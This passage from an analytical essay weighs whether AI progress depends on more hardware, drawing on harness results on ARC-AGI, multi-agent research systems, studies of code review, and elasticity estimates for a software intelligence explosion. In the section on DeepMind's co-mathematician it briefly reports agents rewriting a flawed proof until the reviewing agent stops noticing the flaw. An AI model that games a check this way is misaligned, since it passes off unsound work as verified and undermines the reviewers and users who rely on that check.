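The adapter was cheaper at every setting, so extra compute can't explain its higher scores. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens.

OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC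 Prize later saw a similar effect in its runs with GPT-6 Astra.

It is debatable how much of this counts as integration. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness takes away. Part of the 36-point gap at the "max" setting therefore comes from the adapter restoring that access rather than adding a new ability. ARC Prize keeps the restriction because it believes a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

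The saving in computation is real either way, but a small machine might not get all of it. OpenAI's version allowed 175,000 tokens of context. At the 0.2 MB per token estimated earlier for a typical design, the 30-billion-parameter model in the worked example would need about 35 GB to hold that context, more than the whole memory of an RTX 4090. The card's owner would have to summarise more often and would lose more detail.

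### Systems with several parts

In his 2019 report, Eric Drexler argued for integrating services that together could cover the range of possible tasks. A program would send each request to the most suitable service or combine several of them. For design and planning, he wanted some systems to propose options, others to evaluate them, and people to decide. Engineers could test or replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

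The independent researcher Johan Land tested the idea of separating proposals from evaluation in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Land's system uses three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Some attempts start from a text version of the coloured grids, some start from a picture, and in others the model writes a program that transforms one grid into the next. If the first eight or so attempts agree, the system stops making new ones. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the attempts, and each picks the two answers most likely to be right, because the test allows two guesses.

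ARC Prize published the official results in February 2026.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

The list also had a 54.0 percent entry for Gemini 3 Pro, but that entry used a harness from another company, Poetiq, so it isn't a score for the model alone.

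Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 but cost about 20 times as much ($38.99 versus $1.90). On the assumptions used earlier for the $300 budget, $38.99 pays for as much arithmetic as an RTX 4090 can do in three days at full speed, and $1.90 pays for less than four hours' worth. Some of Land's spending was probably wasted. His own run on the public puzzles scored 76.1 percent at $19.69 per puzzle, but 84 percent of its requests to GPT-5.2 failed and he had to repeat many of them.

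In the public run, most of the system's improvement over a single model probably came from making many attempts. At least one attempt was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system's final guesses were right for 128. Choosing the two most common answers would have solved 120, so the judges added eight, including one where they combined ideas from several wrong attempts.

Variety seems to have helped too. In one puzzle, the solver has to enlarge a small region. Seven of the ten attempts that used pictures solved it, but none of the 11 that used programs did. Another puzzle involves tracing edges, and only attempts that used programs solved it. Land never gave one model 29 attempts in a single format, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from the number of attempts. He says each full run costs about $2,400, which made such comparisons too expensive.

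Google DeepMind built a more elaborate system for mathematicians, described in *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026). A coordinating agent divides a project into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, and reviewing agents check the results. All the agents save their work in shared files, including records of what failed.

In May 2026, the system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48 percent) in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which mathematicians wrote as short research projects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19 percent. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so Google's developers never saw them. But the comparison didn't hold compute fixed. Epoch AI normally limits how many tokens a model can use, whereas Google's system had no such limit and could work for 48 hours. Some of its agents also called Gemini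 Deep Think, which reasons for longer than the base model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the system probably cost more to run than those tested before it. They give no dollar figure, but say an attempt takes about as many model and tool calls as a long session of AI-assisted programming.

An example from Google's internal tests supports Drexler better than the overall score does. On a question about geometric tilings, the system turned the core into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, the kind of program that Fichte and colleagues ran on a 1999 PC. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, working alone, tried to answer by pure theory, which was much harder. On another problem, the system looked up the exact statement of a theorem, while the models alone tried to apply more general theorems whose conditions didn't match.

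Dividing the work also creates new ways to fail. An agent that can't repair a flawed proof sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewing agent no longer notices the flaw. At other times, the agents never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each revision.

These two systems support Drexler's idea of dividing up the work, but they don't show that the parts can be small. Most of their parts are leading general models, which the software calls many times with different instructions. Land tried using a different company's model for each judge, but three copies of GPT-5.2 did better. Someone with only a gaming graphics card could run the SAT solver but not the models that control when it runs.

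### Earlier gains from tools and prompts

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from such additions. This is how many times more training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount without the addition. For example, Toolformer's developers trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the tools had a gain of more than 20 on those tests.

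| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 | 0.1% | Same |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans and revises its code | More than 10 | None | 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

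Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5. Each gain applies only to tests that suit the technique; a calculator, for example, doesn't help with translation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Multiplying the gains together would be a mistake, for the reason Gundlach and colleagues found when they took a language model apart.

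The last column matters most to the owner of a gaming card. Toolformer is small enough to run at home, and its tools add little computation. The other techniques in the table can lengthen a wait from a few seconds to several minutes. Davidson and colleagues also note that many techniques only work once a model is large enough, so those techniques can't substitute for scale.

### Whether the next model absorbs the gain

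People who trust in scale can reply that general methods will soon overtake harnesses, as Richard Sutton says they do other hand-built aids. Recent results fit this pattern well.

Land wrote in February that models released since his December submission had already narrowed the gap, at a fraction of the cost. GPT-5.5, released in April, solved 79 percent of ARC-AGI-2 in the US government test described earlier, more than his system had. Google's 48 percent on FrontierMath was beaten by a wide margin about four months later, when OpenAI reported 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September, though Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, well above the 38.3 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached with OpenAI's better settings weeks earlier, though on different games. In each case, a better harness put its builders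 ahead by a few months at most.

But a new model can overtake an old system and still benefit from a harness. If new models absorbed the gain, the same harness would help them less than it helped the old ones. On ARC-AGI-3, retained reasoning and compaction helped the newer model more, adding 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 25 to GPT-5.6 Sol's. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. If so, Claude Opus 5 with that harness did better than GPT-6 Astra does in the Standard harness, even though GPT-6 Astra's Standard score is twice Claude Opus 5's. But these scores are so close to 100 percent that the test can't show whether future models will gain as much.

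Absorption also doesn't necessarily save computation. Two of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied, step-by-step reasoning and training on human feedback, are now ordinary parts of how companies build models. Users no longer have to ask for the reasoning, but the model still has to generate it. Specialised tools are harder to absorb. A language model that imitated a SAT solver one token at a time would use far more computation than the solver does, so the solver is worth keeping however good the model becomes.

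Models may instead take over building the harness. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. This is a small example of developing new services, which Drexler considered the most important service, though it took a frontier model to do it.

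### From writing code to finished software

Companies also have to fit AI into the way their employees work, and the best data on this comes from software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

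| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work in the next stage.

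A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let A be the amount of code, H the human effort that turns it into a product, and Y the finished output. If A and H have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

Y = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

With A and H both at 1, Y is 1. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, Y rises to 1.24. Even if A were infinite, Y would be only 1.26. At that point, more chips for writing code would be worth almost nothing. The equal weights are illustrative, and the full model has several stages.

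The number of releases may understate the gain, because each release could contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for internal use. But in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, they found that the number of new apps had risen while total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to find them.

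### When reviewers can't keep up

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the same problem using records from 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 to 44 a month per active developer. After comparing developers with their coworkers in the same months, the researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI, though they warn that developers chose when and how much to use it.

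The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with written human comments fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent.

This company put no limit on how much its developers could spend on AI, so hardware did not hold it back. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on its main coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

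Review is also declining elsewhere, though less evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI involvement, and the rate for those with AI involvement was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific AI users account for much of it.

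How long human review remains a bottleneck depends on how much companies can trust automated review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise as human review declined. Some of the human checking may have been unnecessary, but this measure misses faults that appear later and code that becomes hard to maintain. If models become reliable enough to check one another's work, companies could turn much more of their extra code into finished products. They would then need computing power to check code as well as write it.

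## Whether software progress itself needs more hardware

Programming AI experiments faster doesn't help much if there aren't enough computers to run them. A program that does expert work on a gaming graphics card may be possible, but finding it could take years of experiments on much larger machines.

### What researchers use compute for

Researchers use compute to test ideas. They change one detail of a model, train it, and see whether the loss falls. They also need compute to confirm that an idea still works on a large model. According to Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work on large models but not on small ones. Ho thinks that teaching a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought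 of it in 2019.

Once AI systems do some of the research, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running those systems and running their experiments. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the experiments usually cost far more than running the AI agents.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems able to do AI research could improve their own software, then use the improved versions to improve it further. If progress kept accelerating this way without new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Whether one is possible depends largely on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

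### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose researchers' wages double and the price of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, a laboratory would use 2^2, or four, times as many chips per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as many, because chips are a poor replacement for people. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. This meaning of "complements" is stricter than the everyday one, since even substitutes can make each other more useful.

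The elasticity also determines how fast software would progress if AI supplied a huge number of researchers but no new chips. The table shows that pace as a multiple of today's, using economists' standard formula with equal weight on researchers and compute.

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
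| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and hardware is below 1, adding researchers without adding hardware can speed up software progress only to a limit. A laboratory near that limit would probably slow down again unless it bought more chips, because each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last.

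### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each one, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the price of renting compute and the amount of compute used for research. They then fitted:

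ln(research compute ÷ employees) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant for each company

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had increased their use of it so much that its share of their research spending rose. By this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and adding many AI researchers could speed up progress enormously.

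Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. They calculated this by dividing each company's research compute by its training compute for the year. If both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

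The result reverses because the price of compute and the price of a near-frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. If the price of compute halves while training runs grow tenfold, an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of a training run's compute costs five times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute in both versions. If we think of them as buying raw computation, they bought much more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that it was replacing people. But near-frontier experiments had become more expensive, so spending a growing share on them suggests that the companies couldn't do without them.

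The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a news report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. They also point out that if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The answer changed completely, which is a good reason to doubt the high elasticity but not enough to establish the low one.

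### How small an experiment can be

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of compute might not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. Economists' estimates for other industries imply that unlimited researchers could speed up AI software progress by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the estimate. One estimate for American manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, implies a limit of about 6. Davidson finds any limit below 10 implausible, because unlimited researchers could design much better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code. He adds that the industrial studies typically cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI might multiply research labour by many thousands.

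Davidson thinks that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that where it falls in that range matters little at first. By the formula behind the table, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress 32-fold at 1 and 10-fold at 0.83, which would still fit ten years of software progress into one.

Davidson has two replies to the claim that researchers need near-frontier experiments. First, they may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of a laboratory's compute. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen a lot over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If a shortage of these experiments were limiting software progress, that progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. He adds that better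 software reduces the compute each experiment needs at a given level of capability, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same number of chips.

The first transformers are a good example for him. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues at Google trained the larger of their two main models on eight GPUs in three and a half days. They estimated that training took 2.3e19 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could do in just over three days at full speed. That was enough to show that the design beat earlier translation systems, but much larger training runs were needed to show how far the advantage would grow.

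Josephson calls Davidson's argument fair but replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. Leading laboratories now run small experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Running 100 of these chips for a day at 40 percent of their top speed performs about 3.5e21 FLOP. That is roughly a thirty-thousandth of a 1e26 FLOP training run, but an RTX 4090 would take 16 months to do the same amount of computation.

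Josephson and Davidson disagree less than it seems. Josephson thinks experiments of this medium size, guided by theory and judgement, are probably enough to find promising scale-dependent improvements without constantly doing frontier-sized runs. A large laboratory could therefore make considerable progress without buying more chips, as Davidson expects, but someone with a single gaming card could not do the same research. Josephson's evidence about large advances is limited, however, because nearly all the scale-dependent advances his team found were the transformer and designs derived from it.

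Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm to avoid the problem, because a small group might well find it using existing hardware. If he is right that it resembles the brain's learning method, we can infer little from the transformer's history about how much compute it would take to discover the new algorithm.

But even an efficient learner may need long tests. By Byrnes's figures for the brain, a thousand trials of twenty years' learning each would take 6e25 FLOP, three times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. If researchers could recognise a good learner after two years instead of twenty, as parents can with a child, the trials would need a tenth of the compute. They would then have to predict from a short trial how the learner would turn out, which is another form of extrapolating from small experiments.

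### Doing old tasks cheaply and doing new ones

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on the compute that runs AI researchers. He criticises the standard economic model for treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

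Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on research tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Writing better code with the same compute counts as efficiency, because the task isn't new. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

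To see whether efficiency improves fast enough, he compares its growth with the growth of research staff. His central estimates are that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year and that leading laboratories' staff grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms is:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of total research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. For an explosion, each doubling of effort must at least double efficiency, because the extra efficiency has to supply the research effort for the next doubling.

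Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. He estimates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do. His measure of capability growth, which also has to exceed 1, is 3.45.

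Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, both were above 1. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The result depends most on the yearly rate of efficiency progress, which is disputed. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

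He also leaves out the compute that laboratories use for experiments and for training new models, and says his model can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would prevent an explosion. His 49 percent therefore depends on the assumption that AI researchers can always get the experimental results they need.

That assumption could make a large difference. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If the elasticity is 1 and the number of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers increases only the remaining third of the research input, so estimates of the returns to research have to be divided by about three. Their central estimate for language models, which Tadepalli gives as 1.89, would fall to 0.63, too low for an explosion.

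Ho adds in his Epoch AI review that such models also leave out training compute as a source of software progress. If much of the measured progress came from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs, researchers contributed less to it, and adding more researchers would help less. But better data might still bring large gains without larger runs. Ho gives roughly a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year. Davidson gives 10 to 40 percent for an equally large gain in effective compute without more hardware. Their forecasts overlap even though Ho thinks a shortage of compute is a bigger obstacle than Davidson does.

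Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the improvements each group finds. Random budgets would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's study, which had to infer the value of compute from what companies chose to buy. They concede that an experiment at the largest scales would need as much compute as a leading company's training run, which few organisations can afford.

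### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). One question asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents expected the greatest loss if the cost of computing had fallen only half as far. They expected the smallest losses from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms, with funding and the effort put into training data in between. They thought all five had contributed substantially, which counts against the idea that cheap computing explains nearly everything.

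The ranking is less informative than it looks, because "half" meant different things for different inputs. For computing, the survey halved the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. If the cost had fallen 100-fold in a decade, halving that would make it tenfold, leaving researchers with a tenth as much computing power for their money at the end of the decade, whereas halving researchers' effort removes only half of it. The researchers who ran the survey also suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, since surprisingly many said progress would have been unaffected or would have vanished entirely.

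*Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 survey, asked participants how unlimited computing power would affect the pace of AI progress. About 51 percent expected progress to go at least twice as fast. The rest expected a smaller effect, which suggests that they also saw ideas or skilled people as a serious limit. All of them answered before GPT-3 showed how much language models could improve with larger training runs.

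### If compute grows more slowly

AI companies may not be able to keep increasing their compute at the present rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay progress. They assume that experimental compute is what limits the search for better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Both METR's time horizon and the compute used for research and training grew at fairly steady rates until 2025. Under their assumptions, the two growth rates must then be proportional:

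future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If the horizon now doubles every seven months and the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon will double every 14 months instead. Getting from tasks of one hour to tasks of one working month, about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings, so the wait would increase from 4.3 to 8.6 years.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay is longer because more of the progress toward the 80 percent rate takes place during the slowdown.

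A check of part of the theory used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained in much the same way. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This is reasonable evidence that more training compute lengthens the horizon. However, the predicted delays are so long because the theory also assumes that better algorithms depend on experimental compute, and the check doesn't test that assumption.

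METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. Ho's observation that models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little also seems to favour the milder view. But total research compute may have grown faster than the largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022.

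The horizon has also been growing faster. METR's updated figures, which Tadepalli uses, show it doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with the seven months Whitfill and colleagues started from. If the faster trend holds, AI systems could complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and the delay would mainly affect longer tasks and work that has to be highly reliable.
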